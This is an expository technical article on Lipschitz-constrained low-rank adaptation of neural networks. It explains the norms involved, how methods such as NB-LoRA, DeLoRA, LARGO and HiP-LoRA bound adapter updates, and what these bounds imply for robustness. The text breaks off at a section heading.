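# Lipschitz-constrained low-rank adaptation: robustness, generalisation and the cost in task accuracy

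## Low-rank adapters and Lipschitz constants

Fine-tuning takes a neural network pretrained on a large general dataset and trains it further on a smaller one to improve its performance on a particular task. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, does this with less computation by keeping the pretrained weights fixed and training only a small addition to them. A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change for a given change in its input. Lipschitz-constrained low-rank adaptation combines the two ideas by limiting how large LoRA's addition, or the resulting weight, can grow. Its proponents hope the model will perform better on new data and be harder to mislead with small changes to the input.

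### The adapter

Most of the parameters of a large language model sit in weight matrices. A layer receives a vector of numbers x, multiplies it by its matrix W and passes on the result. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of every matrix, so each new task requires its own copy of the whole model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a task requires is much simpler than the matrix it changes. They froze the pretrained matrix W0, the base weight, and trained a product of two thin matrices beside it:

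W = W0 + ΔW, with ΔW = sBA.

If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is far smaller than d or k. The scale s is α/r, where α is a constant the user picks before training. The product BA has the same shape as W0, but its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can act, is at most r. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW is zero and the model starts identical to the pretrained one. After training, the user can add ΔW to W0 and store the sum, so the adapted model runs as fast as a fully fine-tuned one.

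Low-rank adapters have far fewer trainable parameters than the matrices they adapt. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 entries, while the adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4 per cent as many. The saving over a whole model is larger if only some matrices receive adapters. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted just two kinds of matrix in the attention layers at rank 4, which shrank the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapters maintained task performance. On RoBERTa-base, a much smaller model, adapters with 0.3 million trainable parameters averaged 87.2 on the GLUE set of language-understanding tasks, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning of 125 million parameters. Hu and colleagues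 took the full fine-tuning score from earlier work.

A low-rank update can still be large. Multiplying B by a thousand leaves the rank of BA unchanged but makes its effect on every input a thousand times larger. *Norm-Bounded Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester, 2025) therefore treats rank and norm as separate measures of size and restricts both. An ordinary LoRA adapter restricts only the rank, so it is the baseline for judging adapters that also constrain the norm.

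### Singular values and norms

Every matrix acts on vectors in the same way: it rotates or reflects them, stretches or shrinks them along a set of perpendicular axes, and rotates or reflects them again. The stretching factors are the singular values, written σ1, σ2 and so on from the largest down, and the number of them above zero is the rank. Three common norms summarise them:

- the spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ1;
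- the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the square root of the sum of all squared entries of the matrix;
- the nuclear norm is their plain sum.

A matrix with singular values 4 and 3 has a spectral norm of 4, a Frobenius norm of 5 and a nuclear norm of 7. The spectral norm is always the smallest of the three and the nuclear norm the largest, and for a matrix of rank r the nuclear norm is at most r times the spectral norm. For a rank-8 update, a cap on any one of these norms therefore caps the other two to within a factor of eight. The choice of norm matters much more for a full weight matrix of width 4,096, where the nuclear norm can be as much as 4,096 times the spectral norm.

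### The Lipschitz constant of a layer and of a network

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K ‖x − y‖.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest K such that the distance between any two outputs is at most K times the distance between their inputs. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) defines it for any choice of distance on the inputs and on the outputs, so a quoted constant is incomplete unless both distances are stated. Euclidean distance is the usual choice and is used below unless stated otherwise. The constant may be local, meaning that it covers only part of the input space. For example, x² has no finite global constant because its slope grows without limit, but between −1 and 1 its constant is 2. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) uses a narrower version of the local constant,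 which fixes one nominal input and compares other inputs only with that one.

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer f(x) = Wx + b is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value σ1. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so f(x) − f(y) = W(x − y). W multiplies the component of x − y along each right singular vector by the corresponding singular value. None of these values exceeds σ1, so W(x − y) is at most σ1 times as long as x − y. It is exactly σ1 times as long when x − y lies along the first right singular vector, so no smaller constant works.

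For layers in sequence, the constants multiply. If f has constant K1 and g has constant K2, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ K2 ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K2 K1 ‖x − y‖.

Repeating this step gives a bound for a network of any depth, provided that the product also includes the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions between the linear layers. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) lists constants of 1 for ReLU, 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU. A ReLU network with three linear layers of spectral norm 2, 3 and 1.5 therefore has a constant of at most 9. The true value may be far lower, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most.

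Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need two additions to this rule. A residual block, which adds its input back to its output, has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the part it wraps. Standard dot-product self-attention, which relates the words of a text to one another, has no finite global constant. As Luo and colleagues explain, its bound grows with the size of the input and the length of the sequence, so limiting the attention weights gives a guarantee only for inputs of limited size.

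### What an update does to the constant

Adding an adapter's update to W0 can raise, lower or preserve its spectral norm. For example, let W0 be diag(2, 1), which has spectral norm 2, and let the adapter add a rank-one update of norm 0.5 (the three norms are equal for a rank-one matrix).

| What the update does | New weight | New spectral norm |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens the first direction | diag(2.5, 1) | 2.5 |
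| Strengthens the second direction | diag(2, 1.5) | 2 |
| Weakens the first direction | diag(1.5, 1) | 1.5 |

By the triangle inequality, the new spectral norm can differ from the old one by at most the spectral norm of the update, which is 0.5 here. Where the new norm falls within this range depends on the update's direction, which cannot be determined from its norm. In the second row, the response along the second coordinate grows by half, but the layer's Lipschitz constant stays at 2.

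Two kinds of constraint follow, and they protect different things. An update bound limits only the norm of ΔW. Wang and colleagues use this constraint partly to limit forgetting, in which fine-tuning erodes abilities the model already had. To a first approximation, the loss on the old data changes in proportion to ΔW applied to the old inputs, so a small ΔW should leave old behaviour mostly intact. But an update bound leaves the base weight W0 unchanged. If W0 has a spectral norm of 50, an update bound of 0.5 guarantees only that the final norm is at most 50.5.

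A full-weight bound limits the norm of W0 + ΔW, the matrix applied to the inputs, and so directly limits the layer's Lipschitz constant. However, it still permits large updates. For example, subtracting 4 from the first entry of diag(2, 1) gives diag(−2, 1), which still has a spectral norm of 2. A full-weight bound of 2 allows this change, even though the update has a norm of 4 and reverses the sign of the layer's response to the first input coordinate. Preserving the old behaviour while keeping the constant low may therefore require bounds on both the update and the full weights. The next section covers how training enforces these bounds.

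### Three uses of the word "Lipschitz"

Papers on LoRA use the word "Lipschitz" for at least three different properties, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. A network with a single weight w, f(x) = wx, is enough to distinguish them.

Sensitivity to inputs is the subject here. Hold w fixed, change x, and the output changes w times as fast.

For sensitivity to parameters, x is fixed and w changes, so the output changes x times as fast as w. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, proves a bound of this kind for whole networks. It considers two networks of the same shape, with L hidden layers, n parameters of size at most M, no layer wider than d, and an activation function with Lipschitz constant C (C and M both at least 1). On inputs between −1 and 1, their outputs differ by at most (2CMd)^L × n times the largest difference between corresponding parameters.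 The "Lipschitz constant of LoRA parameterization" in *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) refers to this second property. The paper uses the constant in a proof about generalisation, and it does not measure how the adapted model reacts to an altered prompt. The first two properties are mathematically linked, because a linear layer multiplies its weights by its inputs and so depends on both in the same way. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) uses that symmetry to relate a network's gradients with respect to its inputs to those with respect to its parameters.

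The third property, Lipschitz gradients or "Lipschitz smoothness", requires that the gradient of the training loss not change too fast as the parameters change. Standard proofs that gradient descent converges rely on it, but LoRA's factorised form generally does not preserve it. Suppose the loss is w²/2. Its gradient is w, which changes at a constant rate of 1. Now write w = ba, as LoRA does. The gradient with respect to a is b²a, which changes at the rate b², and b can be arbitrarily large. *Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA* (Malinovsky, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem in full-sized matrices to the same cause, since the gradient for A contains B as a factor and vice versa. Freezing one of the two matrices removes the problem, and *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) keeps A fixed partly for this reason.

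Mu and Klabjan (2026), in *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent*, proved that despite the loss of smoothness, the smallest squared gradient norm over T training steps still shrinks towards zero, at a rate of 1/log T. If the norms of A and B stay bounded, the rate improves to 1/T. Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many steps at the 1/T rate, but at the 1/log T rate it raises the number of steps to its tenth power. A norm constraint can therefore help training for reasons unrelated to robustness. However, the theorem requires the norms of A and B to be bounded separately. Bounding their product is not enough, since b = 1,000 and a = 0.001 multiply to 1.

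### Adversarial examples and measures of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In image classification, the attacker typically changes the pixels by a total amount that stays under a limit ε in some norm. Text has no such ready-made measure of how large a change is. Luo and colleagues point to the Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another, as a proper distance on which to define a Lipschitz constant for language. This constant differs from one defined on the vectors inside a model, and neither can replace the other without further argument.

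Three measures of accuracy recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack with perturbations up to size ε. Certified accuracy is the share it classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to size ε changes the prediction. For the same norm and ε, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy under any attack. Robust accuracy can overstate a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may find errors that the one used missed.

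A classifier's Lipschitz constant can be used to certify its robustness. The margin of an input is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest other score. Luo and colleagues show that if a classifier has Lipschitz constant K in Euclidean distance, no perturbation smaller than the margin divided by (√2 K) can change a correct answer. With a margin of 2 and K = 4, this radius is about 0.35. Halving K doubles the radius only if the margin stays the same, and a constraint that lowers K may well shrink the margin too.

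### The two claims

The first claim is that bounding the Lipschitz constant improves generalisation, meaning that it narrows the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on training data. Luo and colleagues give the standard argument. Learning theory gives an upper limit on this gap that depends on the complexity of the family of functions from which training selects, and that complexity falls when every function in the family has a small Lipschitz constant. The argument concerns functions in general. It gives only an upper limit, so a model with a large constant may still generalise well.

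The second claim is that a bound reduces adversarial sensitivity. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) tests this on whole networks, with bounds on the full weights, rather than on adapters. It compares two small image classifiers that have nearly the same clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, about 45 per cent, but Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images, the accuracy of the classifier with the lower bound falls more gradually as the attack grows, and fooling it takes larger perturbations. The two also had different optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training, so the bound may not account for the whole difference.

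*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) treats the norms of the adapter matrices A and B as quantities to monitor and penalise while fine-tuning a language model for robustness, and as a measure of how complex the adaptation is. It does not claim that the adapter's norm alone explains robustness, and its complexity argument assumes that A and B stay comparable in scale throughout training.

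## How the constraint is imposed on an adapter

There are four main ways to bound an adapter during training: parameterise the update so that it cannot exceed the limit, add a penalty to the loss when a norm grows too large, move the weights back whenever they leave an allowed set, or edit the singular values directly. The choice determines how much computation the constraint adds and whether the limit holds exactly.

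### Building the limit into the parameters

Norm-bounded low-rank adaptation (NB-LoRA), the method of Wang and colleagues, caps every singular value of the update. The user picks r caps, c1 to cr from the largest down, and places them on the diagonal of an r × r matrix C. The update is

ΔW = 2BCA, with AAᵀ + BᵀB = I,

where ᵀ marks a transposed matrix and I is the identity matrix. The condition on the right ties the two factors together, so that one can grow only if the other shrinks. It guarantees that the j-th singular value of ΔW is at most cj.

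The reason is easiest to see when every matrix is a single number. The condition becomes a² + b² = 1 and the update becomes 2cab. Since (|a| − |b|)² cannot be negative, 2|ab| is at most a² + b², which is 1. The update therefore has size at most c.

For matrices, Wang and colleagues use a version of the same inequality: for any P and Q with r rows, the j-th singular value of 2PᵀQ is at most the j-th singular value of PPᵀ + QQᵀ. Let √C be the diagonal matrix of the square roots of the caps, and set P = √C Bᵀ and Q = √C A. Then 2PᵀQ is the update 2BCA, while

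PPᵀ + QQᵀ = √C (BᵀB + AAᵀ) √C = C.

The singular values of C are the caps themselves, which gives the result.

Ordinary gradient descent would break the condition on A and B at its first step. NB-LoRA therefore trains two free matrices of the same shapes, Ã and B̃, and computes A and B from them with a Cayley map. The program stacks Ãᵀ on top of B̃ to make one tall matrix with r columns. It calls the top r rows X and the remaining rows Y, and computes

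Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY.

The output is another tall matrix, with (I − Z)(I + Z)⁻¹ on top and −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹ below. Its first k rows are Aᵀ and its last d rows are B.

The columns of this output always have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which is equivalent to AAᵀ + BᵀB = I. Multiplying the output's transpose by the output gives (I − Z)ᵀ(I − Z) + 4YᵀY, with the inverse of (I + Z)ᵀ on its left and the inverse of I + Z on its right. Because Z + Zᵀ = 2YᵀY, the middle factor equals (I + Z)ᵀ(I + Z), so the whole product is I. The inverse of I + Z always exists, since vᵀ(I + Z)v = ‖v‖² + ‖Yv‖² is positive for every nonzero v.

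With single numbers, the map sends y to the point (a, b) = ((1 − y²)/(1 + y²), −2y/(1 + y²)) on the unit circle, and the update is 2abc. If y = 0.5, then a = 0.6 and b = −0.8, so the update is 2 × 0.6 × (−0.8) × c = −0.96c. The update stays between −c and c for every value of y.

### Whether the form covers every permitted update

A form that respects the caps could still exclude useful updates. Wang and colleagues prove that NB-LoRA excludes none: for every matrix whose singular values respect the caps, some Ã and B̃ produce it. The proof constructs them. Take a target update with singular values σ1 to σr, and let t be the ratio σj/cj, which lies between 0 and 1. Along the j-th direction, give A and B the strengths

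a = (√(1 + t) + √(1 − t))/2 and b = (√(1 + t) − √(1 − t))/2.

Then a² + b² = 1 and 2ab = t, so the condition holds and the update has the required singular value. For t = 0.6, a is about 0.949 and b about 0.316.

The Cayley map cannot produce every pair of factors that meets the condition. In the single-number case, for example, it never produces the point (−1, 0). However, flipping the sign of a row of A and the matching column of B leaves their product unchanged, and Wang and colleagues show that some choice of flips always turns the pair into one the map can produce.

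The user can limit the spectral norm of the whole update to δ by setting every cap to δ. For a nuclear-norm limit of δ, the caps must add up to δ, and the split is learned during training. At rank 4 with δ = 8, the caps might begin at 2 each and end at 5, 1, 1 and 1. NB-LoRA computes the shares with a softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. Because no share is ever exactly zero, NB-LoRA cannot produce an update whose nuclear norm is δ and whose rank is below r, though it can come arbitrarily close to one.

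The choice of norm strongly affects the Lipschitz guarantee. Wang and colleagues' default limits give an average cap of about 1 under each norm, so the adapters operate at a similar scale, but their worst cases differ widely.

| Norm that the user limits | Default limit at rank r | Spectral norm the limit allows at rank 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | r | up to 128 |
| Frobenius | √r | up to 11.3 |
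| Spectral | 1 | up to 1 |

The same caution applies when the limit is a fraction of the base weight's norm, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers. Suppose W0 is 768 × 768 and all its singular values are 1. Its nuclear norm is 768, so a limit of 10 per cent allows an update with a nuclear norm of up to 76.8. If training puts nearly all of that into one singular direction, the layer's Lipschitz constant can rise from 1 to almost 78.

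The NB-LoRA paper writes the update as 2AᵀSB in one version and 2BᵀSA in another, where S is the matrix of caps. This swaps the names of the factors but leaves the set of permitted updates the same. Some experiments limit the nuclear norm to 400 for Llama models and 300 for Mistral-7B, while others set the limit equal to the rank.

### Starting point and cost of NB-LoRA

NB-LoRA can apply the usual LoRA initialisation to Ã and B̃. The Cayley map then gives B = 0 and an A whose rows have length 1. In ordinary LoRA, A often starts small, so the first gradients for B are small too. Wang and colleagues argue that the larger A speeds up early training, and that the limit on both factors keeps later gradients from growing too large.

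The NB-LoRA paper also considers a more obvious design, ΔW = UDVᵀ, in which U and V have perpendicular unit columns and D is a diagonal matrix with bounded entries. This design can produce the same updates as NB-LoRA, but it needs two matrix inversions instead of one. In addition, ΔW can start at zero only if D is zero, and then the first gradients for U and V are also zero.

The joint condition keeps the spectral norms of A and B each at or below 1. Mu and Klabjan's faster convergence rate requires such separate bounds, but their theorem covers gradient descent on A and B themselves, whereas NB-LoRA trains Ã and B̃.

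The main extra work is inverting an r × r matrix for each adapted layer, which is small next to the layer's own weights. On Llama-2-7B at rank 128, Wang and colleagues measured a training time of 20 minutes 15 seconds for NB-LoRA and 17 minutes 32 seconds for PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the largest singular directions of W0. Peak memory was 64.05 gigabytes for NB-LoRA and 62.96 for PiSSA. On Llama-3-70B, NB-LoRA took 185 minutes and ordinary LoRA 169, and NB-LoRA used about 5 per cent more memory. A hand-written gradient calculation reduces NB-LoRA's memory use by recovering Y from other stored results instead of keeping a copy. In one comparison it cut memory from 69.52 to 67.19 gigabytes.

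The limit holds at every training step, apart from rounding error. The user can still merge the finished update into W0, so the constraint adds no computation when the model runs.

### DeLoRA: separating direction from strength

DeLoRA, which Massimo Bini, Leander Girrbach and Zeynep Akata introduced in 2025, also builds a limit into the update. An ordinary LoRA product is a sum of r pieces, each made from one column bi of B and one row ai of A. DeLoRA divides each piece by the lengths of its column and row, so that only their directions matter, and sets the overall strength with a separate number δ:

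ΔW = (δ/r) × the sum over i of bi ai / (‖bi‖ ‖ai‖).

Every piece in the sum has norm 1, so by the triangle inequality the total has norm at most δ. This holds for the Frobenius norm, the one Wang and colleagues discuss, and for the spectral and nuclear norms, because all three are equal for a rank-one matrix. The calculation uses only the lengths of r columns and r rows, and no matrix inverse.

The limit is exact if δ is fixed, but the update may stay far below it. The sum reaches δ only if all the pieces point the same way. If they are mutually perpendicular, its Frobenius norm is δ/√r, or 2.5 for δ = 10 and rank 16. In a test with δ = 10, Wang and colleagues found that the Frobenius norm of DeLoRA's updates reached only about 2.5, whereas NB-LoRA's came close to its limit. They developed NB-LoRA, but the formula alone shows that such a gap can arise.

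DeLoRA can also train δ, but δ then only describes the current strength of the update and doesn't limit it. When Wang and colleagues trained δ, the norm grew past its starting limit.

DeLoRA's normalised pieces do not vanish when A or B is small, so it subtracts the initial product from the base weight to leave the model unchanged at the start of training. The change from the pretrained weight is then the difference between the current product and the initial one. Each product has norm at most δ, so the norm of the change can be as large as 2δ.

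### Penalising the largest singular value

A penalty leaves A and B free and makes large norms costly. For a full-weight bound of K, the training loss could be

task loss + λ × max(0, σ1(W0 + ΔW) − K)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The program must then estimate σ1 again and again during training. A complete singular value decomposition would be slow, but power iteration finds the largest value using only multiplications of the matrix by a vector. For a matrix W it works as follows:

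1. Pick a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv.
3. Compute Wᵀu, rescale it to length 1, and make it the new v.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take ‖Wv‖ as the estimate of σ1.

Each round multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the component with the largest singular value soon dominates. For W = diag(2, 1) and a start with equal components, the estimate is 1.581 at first, 1.955 after one round and 1.997 after two. Convergence is slower if the two largest singular values are close. If they differ by 1 per cent, the component along the second direction takes about 35 rounds to halve relative to the leading one.

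The program never has to form W0 + ΔW, because

(W0 + sBA)v = W0v + sB(Av).

The program computes W0v + sB(Av), multiplying v by A first to get a vector of r numbers and then multiplying that vector by B. It computes the transposed product the same way, as W0ᵀu + sAᵀ(Bᵀu). Each matrix entry requires one scalar multiplication, so at width 4,096 and rank 8 the adapter adds about 0.4 per cent to the multiplications needed for W0. A round therefore takes about as much computation as passing two tokens through the layer. Forming BA first would take another 134 million multiplications. For an update bound, the program can leave out W0, which reduces the multiplications in each round by a factor of about 256.

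The gradient of σ1 also takes little computation. Once u and v have converged to the leading unit singular vectors, σ1 = uᵀ(W0 + sBA)v, and its gradient is su(Av)ᵀ for B and s(Bᵀu)vᵀ for A. Training programs commonly keep v from one step to the next. Because the weights change little between steps, one or two rounds are then enough to update the estimate.

A penalty does not enforce the limit exactly, because training minimises the sum of the penalty and the task loss. Suppose the task loss is (w − 3)², the limit on w is 1, and the penalty is λ × max(0, w − 1)². The best value of w is (3 + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 2 for λ = 1, 1.2 for λ = 9 and 1.02 for λ = 99, and stays above 1 for any finite λ. Power iteration adds a second source of error. It estimates σ1, the greatest stretch of any unit vector, from the stretch of one vector v, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. A weight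 may therefore exceed the limit while its estimate stays below. A guarantee requires computing the norm accurately after training and using that number instead of the target K.

### Why limits on the separate factors are loose

It is tempting to limit the norms of A and B one at a time, since both are small and easy to measure. The spectral norm of BA is at most the norm of B times the norm of A, so this does give a valid upper limit. But the limit can be far from the true value. Take

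B = diag(1, 0.1) and A = diag(0.1, 1).

A and B both have spectral norm 1, so their norms multiply to 1. But A shrinks the first coordinate and B shrinks the second, so the product BA is diag(0.1, 0.1), which has norm 0.1. If the small entries were zero, BA would be zero while the factor norms still multiplied to 1, so the estimate can be too large by any factor.

The size of the update also depends on whether B amplifies the directions that A outputs most strongly. A and B are equally large in this example, so balancing their overall sizes does not solve the problem. The factor-norm penalty in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* can therefore penalise an adapter heavily even though its update is small.

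The looseness comes from the choice of factors. The same product can be written with both factors equal to √0.1 times the identity, whose norms multiply to exactly 0.1. In general, every update of rank r and spectral norm at most δ can be written as a product of two factors, each with norm at most √δ. Limiting each factor's norm to √δ therefore excludes no permitted update in principle, but during training it may force changes to factors whose product is already well within the limit.

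Weight decay, a standard penalty on the squared size of all trainable parameters, behaves similarly. The nuclear norm of BA is at most half the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of A and B. For the factors above, this bound is 1.01, while the nuclear norm is 0.2. For the rebalanced factors, both are 0.2. Weight decay on A and B therefore penalises the nuclear norm of the update indirectly, and does so accurately only when the factors are well matched.

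The exact singular values of BA are inexpensive to compute. QR factorisation writes a tall matrix as Q times R, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is a small square matrix. Apply it to B and to Aᵀ:

B = QB RB and Aᵀ = QA RA, so BA = QB (RB RAᵀ) QAᵀ.

QB and QA don't change lengths, so the nonzero singular values of BA are those of the r × r matrix between them. At rank 8, this matrix is 8 × 8 whatever the layer's width. The number of operations grows roughly as r²(d + k), which is about half a million at width 4,096, up to a small constant factor. Decomposing the full product would take on the order of 4,096³, or 69 billion. The singular values of the actual update are those of BA multiplied by LoRA's scale s. Since this method is exact and takes so few operations, limiting each factor separately is hard to justify as a way to save computation when the aim is to limit the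 norm of the update.

### Projecting back to an allowed set

Projection corrects the result of an ordinary optimiser step if it falls outside the allowed set. In fine-tuning, it was first applied to full weight matrices. Henry Gouk, Timothy Hospedales and Massimiliano Pontil introduced distance-based fine-tuning in 2021 to keep each matrix close to its pretrained value. They measured the distance by the maximum absolute row sum (MARS), which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of ΔW.

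The MARS norm of a matrix is also a Lipschitz constant. It is the greatest factor by which the matrix can enlarge any vector when a vector's size is measured by its largest entry in absolute value. The spectral norm, which measures the same thing for Euclidean length, can exceed the MARS norm by a factor of up to the square root of the number of rows, which is 64 for a matrix with 4,096 rows. A MARS limit of 0.5 on such a matrix therefore guarantees only that the spectral norm of the update is at most 32.

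In *LARGO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the correction by rescaling rows. If the absolute changes in a row add up to more than the limit γ, the program divides them all by the same number so that the total is γ. It leaves other rows unchanged. With γ = 0.4, the change (0.3, −0.5) has an absolute total of 0.8, so it becomes (0.15, −0.25).

The rescaled row meets the limit exactly, but the row nearest to the original that does so is (0.1, −0.3), found by moving both entries towards zero by 0.2. The difference matters for the theory because, as Zhang and colleagues note, the standard convergence result for projected subgradient descent requires the nearest point.

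The MARS correction could be applied to a LoRA adapter without raising its rank. Row i of BA is row i of B multiplied by A, so shrinking a row of the update only requires shrinking the same row of B. Finding the row totals takes the most computation, because summing the absolute values requires computing every entry of BA.

The trainable projected gradient method (TPGM), a successor from 2023, replaces the single limit γ with a learned limit for each layer. It takes an ordinary step on the training data, projects the weights, measures the loss on validation data, and adjusts each γ to lower that loss. It then projects the original step again with the new limits. Because it adjusts the limits on validation data, TPGM can tighten a limit when a large change helps only on the training set. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the extra loop adds training time and memory. The projection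 meets the current limits exactly, but the user does not know in advance what the final limits will be.

LARGO brings learned limits to LoRA. Its stated constraint limits how far each row of A and B may move from its starting value, with one trainable radius for each factor, γA and γB. Training adjusts the radii in parallel with the factors, which avoids TPGM's separate loop. The formula that produces the weight is

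W = W0 + γAγB × BA / (‖B‖ ‖A‖).

The MARS correction shrinks only the rows that are too large, whereas this formula always rescales the product, even when it is small. LARGO therefore works much like DeLoRA, with the factors setting the direction of the update and the radii setting its strength.

The formula is not equivalent to the one Zhang and colleagues derive it from, which divides by ‖BA‖, although they say it is. Dividing by ‖BA‖ gives an update of norm exactly γAγB, while dividing by ‖B‖‖A‖ gives an update whose norm may be much smaller. In the earlier diagonal example, if the norm is the sum of all absolute entries, each factor has norm 1.1 and the product has norm 0.2, so the update has norm 0.2/1.21, or about 0.17, times γAγB. The product of the radii is still an upper limit, but the formula does not limit the radii, so LARGO provides no fixed cap.

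LARGO's clearest saving over TPGM is in trainable parameters. On a small vision transformer, LARGO trains 0.42 million parameters and TPGM trains 22.5 million. Most of that difference comes from using LoRA, because a LoRA version of TPGM in the same comparison also trains 0.42 million.

### Clipping singular values

Clipping replaces every singular value above the limit with the limit and leaves the others unchanged. If an update has singular values 4 and 1 and the limit is 2, clipping gives 2 and 1. Scaling the whole matrix down would give 2 and 0.5, which needlessly weakens the smaller direction. The clipped matrix is the nearest one in Frobenius distance that meets the spectral-norm limit, so clipping is a projection.

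For a LoRA update, the QR calculation makes this practical. The program decomposes the small middle matrix into UΣVᵀ, clips the entries of Σ, and writes the result back as two new factors, QBU√Σ and √ΣVᵀQAᵀ. The rank does not increase, and the limit holds exactly after each correction. Replacing the factors causes a problem for optimisers such as Adam, because their running averages of past gradients were computed for the old factors.

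Wi and Park (2026), in *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?*, use clipping in a method called SCLoRA. They link the uncontrolled growth of an adapter's singular values to forgetting. They also find that fine-tuning can reuse the components of W0 with large singular values, while those with small singular values need more adaptation. SCLoRA therefore adds trainable singular components, subject to clipping, in a way that depends on the singular values of W0.

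Similar operations are used in whole-network training. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* includes a soft cap that limits singular values without a singular value decomposition. The cap first replaces W with W − αWWᵀW, which keeps the singular directions and changes each singular value σ to σ − ασ³. It then adds back the cubic term computed from the new matrix, which returns small values almost to their original size. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to about 0.973 and a value of 0.1 hardly changes. Applying the cap after every training step holds down the large values. The norm stays under a fixed limit only if each application removes at least as much as one optimiser step can add, so α must suit the size of the steps.

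Another method in that work, the spectral hammer, finds the largest singular value by power iteration and resets it to the limit. This takes little compute, but a second singular value may still be above the limit.

### Budgeting changes to the main directions

*HiP-LoRA* (Chen and Tan, 2026) restricts changes to the base weight W0 according to which of its singular directions they affect. Before training, the method computes the k largest singular values of W0 and their directions. The update then has two parts. The principal part adds φi to the i-th of these singular values and keeps the directions fixed. The residual part is a LoRA product with all components along those k directions removed, on both the input and output sides.

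A penalty discourages changes to the principal part:

λ × the sum over i of wi φi², where wi = σi^γ divided by the sum of all σj^γ.

γ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the largest singular values. If the two leading values are 8 and 2 and γ = 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the penalty for the same change is four times as large in the stronger direction. If γ = 0, all directions have equal weight.

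This is a penalty and sets no maximum, although Chen and Tan call it a stability budget. Even a very large λ would limit only the principal part, because the residual part has no norm limit. HiP-LoRA therefore influences where an adapter makes its changes but guarantees no bound on either the update or the full weight.

The constraint adds little training time or memory. With k = 32 and a residual rank of 16 on Llama-3.1-8B, training ran at 40,000 tokens per second, against 42,000 for ordinary LoRA, and peak memory rose from 78.0 to 78.6 gigabytes. The singular directions have to be computed only once for each base model, which took 18 minutes, and storing them took 0.13 gigabytes.

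As published, the algorithm initialises both residual factors to zero. Each factor's gradient is multiplied by the other factor, so both gradients would stay at zero and the residual part would never train. A working implementation would need to initialise one factor to a nonzero value, as ordinary LoRA does.

### Limiting the full weight

NB-LoRA, DeLoRA, LARGO and HiP-LoRA act only on the update. The simplest way to use them to bound the full weight is through the triangle inequality. The final spectral norm stays at or below K if the update's spectral norm is at most K − σ1(W0), and σ1(W0) has to be measured only once. NB-LoRA can enforce that limit exactly. This method works only if K is larger than σ1(W0), and it restricts updates more than necessary because it assumes that every update strengthens the layer's strongest direction.

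To lower a layer's Lipschitz constant below its pretrained value, the update must weaken the directions that W0 amplifies most, and its rank limits how far the constant can fall. A rank-r update can cancel at most r directions, so the norm of W0 + ΔW can never fall below the (r + 1)-th singular value of W0. If the nine largest singular values of W0 are all close to 10, no rank-8 adapter can bring the layer's constant much below 10, however large the adapter's norm is.

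Clipping W0 + ΔW directly can also break the low-rank form. Resetting one singular value changes the weight by a rank-one matrix, which can raise the rank of the update from r to r + 1. Repeated corrections would keep raising it, and a soft cap changes all the singular values at once. Keeping a rank-r adapter requires cutting the corrected update back to rank r, after which the full weight may exceed the limit again.

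HiP-LoRA's division into two parts suggests a less wasteful method, although Chen and Tan do not use it this way. The principal and residual parts act on perpendicular inputs and produce perpendicular outputs. The spectral norm of the full weight is therefore either the largest |σi + φi| among the k principal directions or the spectral norm of the residual part, whichever is larger. A program could keep the full weight's norm at or below K by capping each |σi + φi| at K and the norm of the residual update at K − σk+1, where σk+1 is the largest singular value of W0 outside the principal directions.

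For example, suppose the two largest singular values of W0 are 10 and 4, K is 10 and k is 1. The triangle-inequality method allows no update. The two-part method allows a residual update of norm up to 6 and also lets training weaken the main direction. The two-part method's guarantee depends on accurate singular directions. HiP-LoRA computes these with a fast randomised method, so an exact bound would have to account for the approximation error.

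## Theory: what a bounded adapter guarantees about sensitivity

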